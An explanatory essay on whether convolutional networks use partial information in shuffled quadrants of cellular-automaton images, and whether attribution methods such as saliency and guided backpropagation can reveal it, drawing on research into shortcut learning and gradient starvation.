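# Whether convolutional networks learn from shuffled image regions, and whether attribution methods can show it

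## Convolutional networks, shuffled images and attribution maps

A convolutional network is an image classifier that slides the same small learned filters over every position of an image. It outputs a class but does not indicate which part of the image led to it. Attribution methods try to identify that part by scoring each input pixel or region for its importance to the network's output. An attribution map is the image of those scores for one input. High scores are supposed to mark what the network used, but low scores are harder to interpret.

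Lei, Zanchettin and colleagues (2024) show this difficulty in *Computational experiments with cellular-automata generated images*. They generated black-and-white images with a simple mathematical rule and trained convolutional networks to tell them from images with the same pixels in random order. In one version, they cut the images into quadrants, left one intact and shuffled the other three in different ways. The networks still classified close to 100% of the test images correctly. One shuffled quadrant had only its rows out of order, so it still held partial information, meaning evidence about the class that survives the loss of some spatial order. But when the quadrants changed places at random from image to image, and only the networks' last layers had been trained on the task, the attribution maps gave only the intact quadrant more than a chance share of importance.

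Either the networks did not use the partial information, or they used it and the attribution methods failed to show it. Lei and colleagues thought the first explanation more likely, based on their other results, but did not test it directly.

### Filters, receptive fields and training

A filter is a small grid of numbers, often three by three. The network lays it over a patch of the image, multiplies each pixel by the number on top of it and adds up the products. The sum measures how well the patch matches the filter's pattern. For example, a filter with +1 down its left column, 0 in the middle and −1 down the right gives zero on a uniform patch and three on a patch with ones at the left and zeros at the right, so it detects vertical edges that are brighter on the left. The network then moves the filter along by a pixel and repeats the calculation until it has covered the image. The sums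 form a new grid, which is the input to the next layer of filters. Between layers the network applies a simple non-linear step, such as replacing every negative number with zero. Without that step, each output of the final layer would be just a weighted sum of the image's pixels, however many layers there were.

A three-by-three filter applies the same nine weights at every position in the image, which is called weight sharing. It needs only nine weights whatever the size of the image, while a unit with a separate weight for each pixel of a 50-by-50 image needs 2,500. Weight sharing also means that a filter that learns a pattern in one part of the image can detect it in any other part. Gilpin (2019), in *Cellular automata as convolutional neural networks*, mentions earlier work in which a one-layer network without weight sharing failed to fully learn a chaotic rule because some regions of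 the system behaved more complexly than others.

The receptive field of a unit is the part of the input image that can affect it. With three-by-three filters, a unit in the first layer has a receptive field of three by three pixels. A unit in the second layer combines nine neighbouring first-layer units, so its receptive field is five by five, and a third layer makes it seven by seven. A pooling layer replaces each small block of values, say two by two, with a single value, often the largest, which halves the width of the grid and loses some information about where in the block the value came from. Pooling also makes receptive fields grow faster. With a pooling layer between the first two layers of filters, the second layer's receptive field is eight by eight instead of five by five. After enough layers a unit's receptive field covers the whole image, but the filters compare near neighbours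 before more distant parts of the image. Fully connected layers, in which each unit has its own weight for every input, usually come last and turn the final grids into a score for each class.

Training sets the network's weights by reducing a loss, a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct class. For each weight, the training program computes the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with that weight, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The program repeats this on small batches of images, a procedure called stochastic gradient descent.

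Lei and colleagues adapted three networks, VGG19, ResNet18 and GoogleNet, that had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In fine-tuning, they trained only the fully connected layers. In retraining, they also trained the convolutional filters, still starting from the ImageNet weights rather than random ones. A fine-tuned network therefore has to classify black-and-white images using filters fitted to colour photographs, and its fully connected layers cannot recover any information those filters discard. The team tested VGG19 on all 256 of the simplest rules without shuffling the quadrants. Fine-tuning fell short of perfect performance on four rules, while retraining performed perfectly on all of them.

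### Kinds of shuffle

"Shuffling" an image can mean several quite different operations. I illustrate them with a grid of sixteen letters, in which each letter stands for a pixel and slashes separate the rows.

| What moves | The grid afterwards | What survives | What the shuffle destroys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | ABCD / EFGH / IJKL / MNOP | everything | nothing |
| Single pixels | GMBK / PDIF / AOHL / NEJC | how often each pixel value occurs | which pixels are neighbours |
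| Patches, here two by two | KLAB / OPEF / CDIJ / GHMN | neighbours inside a patch | the layout of the patches |
| Whole rows | IJKL / ABCD / MNOP / EFGH | neighbours to left and right | which row lies under which |
| Whole columns | CADB / GEHF / KILJ / OMPN | neighbours above and below | which column lies beside which |
| Rows, then columns | KILJ / CADB / OMPN / GEHF | which pixels share a row or a column | neighbours in both directions |
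| Pixels of the top right quadrant | ABHC / EFDG / IJKL / MNOP | everything in the other three quadrants | neighbours inside that quadrant |

Permuting rows and then columns looks much like a full pixel shuffle but is milder. In the table, A, B, C and D are still in one row, though in a different order and place, whereas the pixel shuffle scatters them.

The table shows only one image, so it can't show whether every image gets the same permutation, a distinction that matters as much as any in the table. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) treats the two cases separately. Its "shuffled pixels" condition applies one permutation to all training and test images, while its "random pixels" condition gives each image its own.

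With one fixed permutation, pixel G lands in the top left corner of every image. No information is lost, since anybody who knew the permutation could put the pixels back. But pixels that used to be neighbours, and hence related, now lie far apart, so a three-by-three filter covers nine pixels that have little to do with each other. Ivan (2019), in *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data*, describes this as turning local correlations into long-range ones, which small filters are poorly suited to capture. A fully connected network doesn't have this problem because it has a separate weight for every pixel, so the permutation only renumbers its inputs. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, compared the two kinds of network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. A fixed permutation left the test error of a fully connected network at about 3%, while that of ResNet-50, a convolutional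 network, rose from roughly 2% to between 4% and 6%.

Using a new permutation for each image destroys far more information. There is no common key, G may land anywhere, and only the counts of pixel values reliably remain. In *Beyond Classification*, Ranke, Hübner and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction between methods for disguising images that are reversible with a key and those that permanently discard the order of pixels inside each window. They caution that a network that never receives the key may still be unable to use information that a reversible transformation preserves in principle.

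Ivan also used intermediate shuffles, varying the patch size from single pixels (a full pixel shuffle) to the whole image (no shuffle). In another experiment, Ivan swapped each pixel with a random one within a set distance. This swapping blurs the local pattern at small distances and erases it at large ones.

Shuffling only one region of an image leaves the rest intact. *Source Identification* (2023) uses this as a training exercise, picking one cell of a grid laid over the image and permuting the rows and columns inside it. If the whole image is shuffled, a network has to use whatever evidence remains or fail at the task. If only one region is shuffled, the network may succeed by using the intact part, so its accuracy is weak evidence of whether it could have used the shuffled region.

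### What an attribution map measures

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe feature-attribution methods as dividing the credit for a single prediction among the input features, which for an image are its pixels. Gradient-based methods, such as saliency maps, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, work backwards through the network to estimate how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Perturbation-based methods cover or replace part of the image, run the network again and measure how much the output changes. Occlusion, for example, blanks out one small patch at a time.

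The two families measure different things, so their maps may disagree. Sarpong and Commey go further and argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions. For example, some methods replace pixels, and the scores for the same image can differ depending on whether the replacement pixels are black, grey or blurred.

To study regions of an image, researchers add up the attribution scores in each region. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) divides images into non-overlapping blocks and summarises the scores in each. Lei and colleagues computed each quadrant's fractional importance, which is its share of the image's total attribution. If the scores were spread evenly, each quadrant would have 25%.

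### Elementary cellular automata

The images in the quadrant experiment come from elementary cellular automata, which Stephen Wolfram analysed in 1983 in *Statistical mechanics of cellular automata*. An elementary cellular automaton starts with a row of cells, each 0 or 1, and a rule produces the next row. Each new cell's value depends on the cell directly above it and that cell's left and right neighbours.

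Three cells can form eight patterns, so a rule is just a table of eight outputs. This is the table for rule 90:

| Pattern above | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New cell | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A rule's number is its bottom line read in binary, so 01011010 is 64 + 16 + 8 + 2, or 90. Eight outputs with two choices each make 256 possible rules, numbered 0 to 255.

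Rule 90 has a short description. The new cell is 1 if exactly one of the two neighbours above is 1, and the middle cell makes no difference. Here is a starting row of ten cells with the two rows that follow from it:

| Row | Cells |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 0 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 0 |
| 2 | 0 1 1 1 0 1 0 1 1 0 |
| 3 | 1 1 0 1 0 0 0 1 1 1 |

The second cell of row 2 lies under the pattern 100 and is 1, since exactly one of its two neighbours above is 1. The fifth lies under 111 and is 0, since both neighbours are 1. The row wraps round at the ends, so the first cell takes the tenth as its left neighbour, which gives the pattern 010 and the output 0. Lei and colleagues apply rule 30, whose outputs are 00011110, to the same starting row and get 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 1 0 0 as the second row.

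Stacking the rows, each below the last, makes a square image of black and white pixels when there are as many rows as cells in a row. Researchers have given such images to convolutional networks before and since. *Convolutional Neural Networks for Automated Cellular Automaton Classification* (2024) uses them to sort automata into five classes of behaviour, and *Supervised and unsupervised learning with numerical computation for the Wolfram cellular automata* (2025) reports that two convolutional layers are enough to identify rules with high accuracy from images 30 cells wide.

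Lei and colleagues set a simpler task with two classes. The first contains images generated by a given rule, and the second contains the same images with their pixels shuffled. Both classes therefore have exactly as many ones and zeros, and a network gains nothing by counting them. Under rule 90, single pixels don't help either, because the first row is random, later rows also hold about as many ones as zeros, and a 1 at a given spot is about as likely in one class as in the other. The classes differ in how neighbouring cells relate. Every cell below the first row of a rule 90 image agrees with the table, while a cell in a shuffled image agrees about half the time, by chance.

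The chance that ten neighbouring cells in a row of a shuffled image all agree with rule 90 is about one in a thousand, so a strip two pixels high and twelve wide is nearly enough to determine the class. The relation also fits inside a three-by-three filter, which can cover a cell and the three cells above it. Gilpin proved that a convolutional network can represent any cellular automaton, using a first layer whose receptive field matches the automaton's neighbourhood. He also trained such networks to predict the next state of randomly chosen automata, and succeeded for every rule he tried.

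For some of the 256 rules, unlike rule 90, a network could tell original images from shuffled images by the positions of the 1s, without comparing neighbouring cells. Rule 0, for example, turns every cell to 0 at the first step, so all the 1s in its images lie in the top row, while shuffling scatters them over the whole square.

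## The cellular-automaton experiment that raised the question

Lei and colleagues designed the quadrant experiment to test attribution methods, and its results raised the question of what networks learn from shuffled regions. An attribution map for an ordinary photograph is hard to check because nobody knows for certain which pixels the network used. With a cellular automaton, the experimenters can keep the rule's pattern in one region, destroy it in another, and check whether the map gives the two regions different scores.

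### Images, networks and quadrants

For each elementary rule, Lei and colleagues made a dataset of images measuring 50 by 50 cells, with 8,000 for training, 2,000 for validation and 2,000 for testing. The negative images had all their pixels shuffled, as in the basic task. VGG19, ResNet18 and GoogleNet are designed for colour photographs with three channels, so each network received three identical copies of every image. The team fine-tuned or retrained the networks for 1,000 passes through the training images and kept the version with the lowest validation loss.

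They cut each automaton image into four quadrants of 25 by 25 cells, left one intact and treated the other three differently. In the fixed layout, each treatment had the same position in every image:

| Treatment | Position in the fixed layout | Expected importance |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | top left | highest |
| Shuffled rows | top right | second |
| Shuffled columns | bottom left | third |
| Shuffled both ways | bottom right | lowest |

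In the random layout, the team drew a new arrangement for every image, because in real images the pattern to be learned isn't always in the same place.

The team expected the intact quadrant to rank highest because it has all the information about the rule, and the quadrant shuffled both ways to rank lowest because they took it to have none. They put shuffled rows above shuffled columns because an automaton updates a whole row at once. They did not develop this argument further, and how much can be learned from a row alone depends on the rule.

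Test accuracy was close to 100%, and the intact quadrant alone is enough to explain that. Of its 625 cells, 552 have all three of their neighbors in the row above inside the quadrant too, so a network can check each of them against the rule. In a negative image under rule 90, about half of those checks would fail. A network could therefore classify nearly every image correctly whether or not it had learned anything from the other three quadrants, so the team needed attribution maps to compare the quadrants.

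### Two ambiguities in the shuffling

In their main text, Lei and colleagues describe the last treatment as shuffling all the pixel values in the quadrant, but in the methods section they describe it as shuffling the quadrant's rows and columns, which is a milder operation.

"Shuffled rows" is also ambiguous, since it could mean reordering whole rows or shuffling the cells within each row. The table below shows the result of each possible operation on the top left corner of a rule 90 image, with slashes between the rows.

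| Operation | Cells afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 1001 / 0111 / 1101 / 0100 |
| Put whole rows in a new order | 1101 / 1001 / 0100 / 0111 |
| Shuffle the cells inside each row | 0110 / 1011 / 0111 / 0001 |
| Reorder whole rows, then whole columns | 1110 / 0110 / 1000 / 1101 |
| Shuffle all the cells | 1011 / 0101 / 1100 / 1001 |

Reordering whole rows is the more likely meaning, because the team ranked that quadrant second for keeping intact each row that the automaton produced in one update.

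The ambiguity about the last quadrant matters more, because the team used that quadrant as their measure of noise. Under rule 204, for example, every cell copies the cell above it, so the image consists of vertical stripes. Reordering the rows changes nothing, and reordering the columns only rearranges the stripes. A quadrant shuffled this way would still be easy to tell from a negative image, whereas shuffling all its pixels would remove the stripes.

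### The attribution methods

Most of the methods in the comparison are gradient-based. Saliency scores a pixel by the absolute value of its gradient. Input × gradient multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value. Deconvolution and guided backpropagation discard negative values at the network's non-linear steps during the backward calculation. Guided backpropagation also discards values at units that the image did not activate.

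Integrated gradients compares the image x with a baseline image x′. The score of pixel i is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (the average gradient at pixel i along the straight line from x′ to x).

Lei and colleagues approximated the average with 200 steps. Gradient SHAP estimates a similar quantity from randomly chosen points, and they used five samples.

The baseline for both methods was an image of zeros. If the cells enter the network as 0s and 1s, a cell of value 0 has xᵢ − x′ᵢ = 0 and gets a score of zero, however much the network relies on it. Input × gradient has the same property. This does little harm to the comparison under rule 90, because about half the cells in every quadrant are 0. Under rule 0, however, all the cells in the lower half of the image are 0, so neither lower quadrant can get a nonzero score.

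The team also tried three perturbation-based methods: occlusion, LIME and feature permutation. LIME makes many altered copies of the image and fits a linear model to the network's outputs on those copies. Feature permutation swaps the values of a feature between images.

### Fractional importance and the signal-to-noise ratio

Lei and colleagues compared the quadrants by fractional importance, which is each quadrant's share of the image's total attribution. They computed attribution maps for 13 automaton images from each rule on which the network's test accuracy was above 90%. They then averaged over the roughly 1,000 images that the network assigned to the automaton class with a probability of at least 0.9. This is less than a third of the 3,328 images that all 256 rules would have supplied.

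These averages also combine very different rules. Under rule 0, shuffling a lower quadrant leaves it unchanged, while under rule 90 a shuffle can destroy all the local structure. Averaging them could hide a clear ranking under some rules, or produce a ranking that holds under only a few.

The signal-to-noise ratio compares the two extremes:

signal-to-noise ratio = fractional importance of the intact quadrant ÷ fractional importance of the quadrant shuffled both ways.

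A ratio of 1 means that the map doesn't distinguish the two quadrants. A ratio of 5 could come from shares of 50% and 10%. The other two quadrants would then have 40% between them, and the ratio would be 5 whether they split it equally or one had 30% and the other 10%. The ratio therefore measures how well a method finds the intact quadrant, but only the four separate shares can show whether the method registers partial information.

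### Results by network and layout

The table summarises the results for the gradient-based methods other than deconvolution. A method passes if its shares follow the expected ranking, although Lei and colleagues set no numerical threshold.

| Network | Training | Fixed layout | Random layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | fine-tuned | expected ranking | only the intact quadrant above 25% |
| VGG19 | retrained | expected ranking, with several ratios near 5 | closer to the expected ranking than after fine-tuning |
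| GoogleNet | fine-tuned | expected ranking | only the intact quadrant above 25% |
| GoogleNet | retrained | only two methods pass | two methods with a ratio above 1 |
| ResNet18 | retrained | only two methods pass | methods that succeed on VGG19 fail |

Deconvolution performed at chance level. Its signal-to-noise ratio was close to 1 in the random layout, and even in the fixed layout its maps did not show that the retrained VGG19 must be getting more information from some quadrants than from others. Occlusion, LIME and feature permutation also failed. Occlusion may have failed partly because its 3 × 1 patch hid at most three cells at a time, and a network with hundreds of cells to check can lose three without its confidence dropping much.

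In the fixed layout, the fine-tuned networks' results matched Lei and colleagues' prediction. The intact quadrant had the largest share, followed by shuffled rows, shuffled columns and the quadrant shuffled both ways. Taken at face value, this means the networks used partial information and the maps could show it.

The ranking disappeared when the quadrants changed places. In the fine-tuned networks, only the intact quadrant then received a larger share of the attribution than expected by chance. Guided backpropagation identified it best, followed by saliency and input × gradient. This result led Lei and colleagues to ask whether the networks had not used the partial information or the maps had failed to show it.

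Chance is 25%, which is a demanding standard for a partly shuffled quadrant. The four shares must add up to 100%, so a large share for the intact quadrant lowers the others. If the shares were 55%, 17%, 15% and 13%, only the intact quadrant would be above chance, but the quadrants would still follow the expected ranking. It is better to compare the partly shuffled quadrants with the one shuffled both ways. The two explanations Lei and colleagues offer make sense only if those three shares were also too close to tell apart.

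Retraining brought the results closer to the expected ranking, even in the random layout, and the signal-to-noise ratios fell less than in the fine-tuned networks. The images and attribution methods were the same, so the difference must come from the networks. For fine-tuned networks, which have to work with filters fitted to photographs, this gives the first explanation some support. But it doesn't rule out the second, because these networks may have used the partial information too weakly for it to show up in the maps.

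The retrained GoogleNet is better evidence for the second explanation. It classified the images almost perfectly, so if all the pixels in the last quadrant were shuffled, it must have relied mostly on the other three. Yet Lei and colleagues name only two methods as giving the intact quadrant more importance than the noise quadrant. If most methods can miss the strongest evidence in the image, they can also miss weaker evidence.

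High ratios also need some caution. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) found in *Feature salience* that scores from several of these methods, including deconvolution and integrated gradients, depended more on visible structure in the test image than on what the network had learned.

The group behind the quadrant experiment later reached a different conclusion about which methods to trust. In *Adversarial training and attribution methods enable evaluation of robustness and interpretability*, Santos, Zanchettin and colleagues (2024) outlined the objects in 1,200 photographs by hand and compared the average attribution inside and outside each outline. They judged saliency, integrated gradients and input × gradient reliable, partly because, in networks trained to resist small misleading changes to the image, these methods' signal-to-noise ratios rose with the network's confidence. Guided backpropagation,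 the best method in the quadrant test, did not meet that standard.

The two papers don't necessarily contradict each other. Santos and colleagues did not use VGG19, the network on which guided backpropagation had done well, and Lei and colleagues had already found that a method's success depends heavily on the network. The standards also differ, because the team knew where the intact pattern was in the quadrant experiment, whereas a network can classify a photograph correctly from its background, so a map that highlights the background may be accurate.

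### The top left corner

Lei and colleagues found a confound in their fixed layout. The fine-tuned VGG19 has a built-in bias toward features in the top left corner, where the intact quadrant sits, so part of that quadrant's high share may come from its position.

They describe the preference without explaining it, but the network's pooling layers may be the cause. VGG19 has five, and each halves the width of the grid. The standard PyTorch version drops the leftover row or column at the edge when the width is odd. If the images entered the network at their original size, the width went from 50 to 25, 12, 6, 3 and 1. The last pooling layer would then use only the top-left two-by-two block of a three-by-three grid.

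Those four units are centred on the top left 32 by 32 pixels of the image. That area contains all of the top left quadrant, 28% each of the top right and bottom left quadrants, and 8% of the bottom right. The units have wide receptive fields, so the rest of the image can still affect them, but probably less.

This matters for the whole ranking, because the fixed layout puts the quadrant with the most information at the top left and the one with the least at the bottom right. A network that relied less on pixels further from the top left corner would produce the highest and lowest shares in those same quadrants. That would not explain why shuffled rows ranked above shuffled columns, since the pooling treats those two positions alike. GoogleNet also showed the same ranking after fine-tuning, and no corner preference is reported for it. Position is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation,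 though it could account for much of the VGG19 result.

The random layout removes this bias from the averages because each treatment appears in each corner equally often. But it also changes the network's task, because the same evidence can now appear in any quadrant. So when the ranking disappears, the attribution methods may lack sensitivity, but it is also possible that the networks stopped using the partial information or that, in VGG19, some of the original ranking came from the corner preference.

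### The two explanations

The first explanation is that the networks did not use the partial information. Lei and colleagues write that the networks may be unable to extract it or, because of shortcut learning, not "willing" to. Shortcut learning means relying on an easy predictive pattern instead of a harder or intended one. Here the intact quadrant would be the easy pattern. A network that was unable to use shuffled rows would fail if trained only on them, while one that had relied on the intact quadrant because it was easier might do well.

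They consider the first explanation more likely because learning from shuffled data is harder and therefore less likely. They base this on other experiments in the same paper, in which networks given two competing patterns tended to learn the simpler one. Those experiments measured accuracy on images that combined two different rules and did not include quadrants with shuffled rows or columns, so the results can make the first explanation plausible but can't show that it is correct here.

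A direct test would change the information in a partly shuffled quadrant and measure the effect on the network's output, without relying on an attribution map. Lei and colleagues did not run such a test, and no later study appears to have either. The Amaral Lab's page on Weihua Lei, the paper's first author, lists the work on photographs but no follow-up to the quadrant experiment.

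## The case that the network ignored the shuffled regions

In the quadrant experiment, the intact quadrant alone is enough to classify nearly every image. According to the shortcut account, this is why the networks learned little from the other three. Training corrects errors, so once a network makes very few, it gets almost no further correction and could leave the partial information in a shuffled quadrant unused, even if it could have learned from that quadrant alone.

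### How an easy pattern can end learning

Lei and colleagues trained their networks to minimise the cross-entropy loss. For one image, this is −ln p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. With two classes, p depends only on the lead, which is the correct class's score minus the other's. The gradient of the loss with respect to the lead is p − 1.

| Probability of the correct class | Lead | Loss | Gradient |
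|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.51 | −0.4 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 99.99% | 9.2 | 0.0001 | −0.0001 |

The gradient for any weight is the number in the last column times the rate at which the lead changes with that weight. A weight that could help detect a second pattern therefore gets a correction 40 times smaller at 99% than at 60%, and 4,000 times smaller at 99.99%, however useful the second pattern would be.

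Much of the training may happen in this state. VGG19 was nearly perfect on images from rule 30 before the 100th of its 1,000 passes through the training set. If the network gave the correct class a probability of 99.99% for the remaining 900 passes, together they would supply less than a quarter of the gradient of one pass at 60%.

The gradient shrinks by the same factor for the weights that detect the easy pattern, so the outcome depends on how much the network has learned of each pattern by then. Suppose the correct class's lead is a·s + b·t, where s and t are the strengths of two patterns in every image and the weights a and b start at zero. If p is the probability the network gives the correct class, gradient descent raises a in proportion to (1 − p)s and b in proportion to (1 − p)t. The ratio b/a therefore stays equal to t/s, and the second pattern adds (t/s)² times as much to the lead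 as the first, so a pattern one tenth as strong contributes one hundredth as much.

This linear model discounts the weak pattern but doesn't ignore it. A deep network can ignore it, because it may have to build a detector for the harder pattern over several layers. Until it has that detector, t is close to zero, and the gradient may have vanished by the time the earlier layers can compute the features the detector needs.

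*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation, in an analysis where frequent features slowed the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) showed it in *Gradient Starvation* with points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the two classes, a small network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could just separate the classes, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training and several standard regularisation methods didn't get it to use the vertical coordinate as well.

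Pezeshki and colleagues also proved a version of this for a simplified network with two features whose learning is coupled. Strengthening the stronger feature reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one, though a substantial response can remain.

Pezeshki and colleagues' best evidence that the loss itself matters comes from coloured handwritten digits. The network had to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, and the colour agreed with the label in 80–90% of training images but only 10% of test images. Ordinary training gave 23.7% test accuracy, so the network mostly followed the colour. When they replaced the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large output scores, which stops the network from becoming ever more confident, accuracy rose to 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network trained on grey digits. They tuned the penalty using the test condition, so 68.4% is a best-case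 result.

The optimiser could also matter. Adam, a common choice, divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, which partly cancels a uniform shrinkage in them. In their methods section, Lei and colleagues give a learning rate and a batch size but don't name an optimiser. However, switching to Adam made no difference in the example with points in a plane.

### Which rules a network can learn

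To say which of two patterns is easier, Lei and colleagues needed a scale of difficulty. They used automata with more states and wider neighbourhoods than the elementary ones. If each cell has n possible states and its next state depends on itself and k neighbours, the rule's table has n^(1+k) entries. The latent space entropy is the natural logarithm of that number:

S = (1 + k) ln n.

An elementary automaton has two states and two neighbours, so its table has eight entries and S = ln 8, or 2.08. With three states and two neighbours, the table has 27 entries and S is 3.30. A table with S = 10 has about 22,000 entries.

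The team drew five random rules for each combination of n and k tested, with n from 2 to 6 and k from 2 to 20. The networks again had to tell automaton images from shuffled copies, now with images of 224 by 224 cells and 8,000 training images per rule. The team converted accuracy A into a loss of predictability, 100% × (1 − A)/(1 − 0.5), which is 0% for perfect accuracy, 50% for an accuracy of 75% and 100% for guessing.

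Plotted against S, the results for different n and k fell roughly on one S-shaped curve:

loss of predictability = 100% / (1 + e^(−(S − Sₓ)/w)),

where Sₓ is the midpoint of the transition and w sets its width. All three networks learned rules of low entropy and began to fail as S approached 10. Retraining the filters moved the transition to higher entropies and made it sharper, but didn't remove it. The training sets appeared to be large enough that more images would not have rescued the failures.

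Entropy describes a class of rules, so it can be misleading for a single rule. Rule 0, which turns every cell to 0, and rule 90 both have S = 2.08. Lei and colleagues warn that rules below 10 are probably not all equally learnable.

### Competition within one image

They next tested how much of an image a pattern must fill for a network to learn it. They shuffled all the pixels outside a central square and varied the fraction of the image that the square covered. With five elementary rules at S = 2.08, GoogleNet lost almost no predictability until the square had nearly vanished. With five rules at S = 7.62, its performance fell steadily as the square shrank.

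Some details of this comparison are uncertain. The methods section gives k = 2 for the harder rules, but with two states an entropy of 7.62 requires k = 10 and a table of 2,048 entries. The listed rule numbers are all below 2²¹, so under the numbering used for elementary automata, at most 21 of the 2,048 outputs could be 1. Either the numbering differs or these rules are very unusual for their class. Rule 8, one of the easy rules, is a special case because it leaves only 0s from the third row down, so a network could recognise its central square by the missing 1s.

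The experiment still supports one step of the shortcut account. If a much smaller square is enough for a simple rule, an intact quarter of the image should easily bring the loss close to zero. But the pixels outside the square had no spatial order left, so the experiment can't show whether a network would ignore a region that still contained some evidence.

Lei and colleagues tested competition more directly by joining two automata in one image. One rule generated the left part and another the right, with the image divided either 50:50 or 80:20. To make the negative images, they shuffled each part separately, so no pixels crossed the boundary. The rules came from 18 entropy levels between 3.47 and 18.02, and they paired the lowest level with the highest, the second lowest with the second highest, and so on.

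GoogleNet's performance tracked what it could achieve on the easier rule, whichever side of the image contained that rule and even when that side took up only a fifth of the image. VGG19 and ResNet18 behaved similarly, as did networks trained on images split horizontally. Lei and colleagues concluded that the simplest strongly predictive patterns are "unavoidable attractors of the training dynamics".

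The choice of pairs weakens that conclusion. Except for the pair at 9.7 and 9.89, every image combined a rule below S = 10, which the network could learn, with one at 10.4 or above, which it would have struggled to learn even on its own. The network's reliance on the easier rule in those images is unsurprising, and it is little evidence of how a network chooses between two patterns it can learn. Accuracy is also weak evidence that the network ignored the harder rule when the easier one is enough for a near-perfect score, because a network that used both would score the same.

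One exception was that when the two rules were similarly difficult, GoogleNet did worse than it would have done with the easier rule alone, and worse still if the easier rule had the smaller part. If the network had ignored the second pattern, adding it should not have hurt performance. The two patterns may have competed for the same filters, or each may have acted as noise while the network learned the other. In either case, the second region affected training even though it didn't help.

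### Evidence from other images

Lei and colleagues added to an established line of research. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues argued in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) that many of deep learning's failures are symptoms of shortcut learning. In later experiments, researchers gave networks several usable patterns at once, then changed one at a time to see which ones the predictions depended on.

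The closest parallel to the quadrants is an experiment by Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to find simple functions when more complex ones would also fit. Each image had a handwritten digit in one half and a photograph of a vehicle in the other. A 0 always came with a car and a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. They trained four convolutional networks, including GoogleNet, and then replaced one half of each test image with a half chosen without regard to the class. Replacing the vehicles had essentially no effect on the output scores, while replacing the digits reduced accuracy to chance. Yet GoogleNet reached 95.4% accuracy when it had only the vehicles to learn from.

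This experiment avoids both weaknesses of the two-rule images, because the neglected half was learnable and the test directly measured its effect on the output. Shah and colleagues also found the bias in fully connected networks trained on artificial data, which relied on a simple feature with 95% predictive power instead of complex ones with 100%.

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) found less extreme behaviour when they trained networks on drawings of simple shapes in which colour, shape, size and orientation each identified the class perfectly. A fully connected network and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, relied almost exclusively on colour. ResNet20, the only convolutional network in the comparison, also relied mainly on colour but made some use of the other cues. When the researchers removed colour from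 the set of cues, the networks relied on size instead.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separated two reasons why a network might use a feature, its predictivity (how reliably it indicates the class) and its availability (how easily the network can extract it). They drew a circle and a square in each image, gave each a colour that indicated the class, and varied their sizes. ResNet18 relied more on the larger object when the two were equally predictive, and sometimes even when the larger one was less predictive. In the quadrant experiment, the intact quadrant's evidence is more predictive and, because it covers more cells, more available.

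Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, found the same bias in a small fully connected network trained on the combined digits and vehicles. The network ignored the vehicles, even with Muon, a newer optimiser that gives relatively more gradient to less prominent features. Yunis then retrained the network over many rounds, each time blocking the three strongest directions that each weight matrix had in every earlier round. In late rounds, swapping the cars and trucks caused errors on more than 60% of images. The same network could therefore learn from the vehicles once it could no longer rely on the digits. When Yunis applied the method to a larger image classifier, it didn't produce more varied features than ordinary retraining.

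In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) used patterns closer to those of an automaton. The networks had to learn parities, that is, whether the number of 1s in certain hidden positions is odd or even. Rule 90 similarly sets each cell to the parity of two cells above it. Given two parities of different size and reliability, Paren's fully connected networks and transformers always learned to use the more reliable one once they had at least 80,000 training examples. With enough data, networks can therefore favor a more reliable pattern over a simpler one. Paren didn't test convolutional networks. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) extends the theory of shortcuts to XOR, the two-input parity that Rule 90 uses.

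*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for when networks change features. It treats a trained network as minimising C + N·D, where C is the bits needed to describe the model, N is the number of training examples and D is the extra bits needed per label because the model's predictions are imperfect. A simple model with a small C has the lower total when data are scarce, and a more accurate model with a small D has the lower total when data are plentiful. On coloured digits, the training-set sizes at which networks changed features had a correlation of 0.976 with the predicted sizes, although the networks changed gradually and the theory predicts a sudden switch.

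The formula supports the shortcut account of the quadrants. A model that reads only the intact quadrant already classifies almost perfectly, so D is close to zero and more training images would not favour learning a second pattern. Paren's result doesn't contradict this, because in that case the easier pattern left errors that the better one could correct.

### A damaged copy of the same rule

In most of these experiments, the neglected pattern needed its own detector. A filter that recognises the stroke of a digit is little help in recognising trucks, and a detector for the rule on the left of an image is generally no use for a different rule on the right. The partly shuffled quadrants, however, contain damaged copies of the rule that the network learns from the intact quadrant. A convolutional network applies the same filters to all four quadrants, so it responds to whatever survives of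 the rule without learning anything new.

Theories of training often assume that strong and weak evidence don't share features. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) divides a network's neurons into "core" and "shortcut" groups that don't overlap. Pezeshki and colleagues treat features as orthogonal directions, and Marty and colleagues compare models that use entirely separate features. In the quadrant experiment, however, one filter can detect both the strong and the weak evidence. The gradient from the intact quadrant then trains that filter for both, so the weak evidence doesn't lack a detector.

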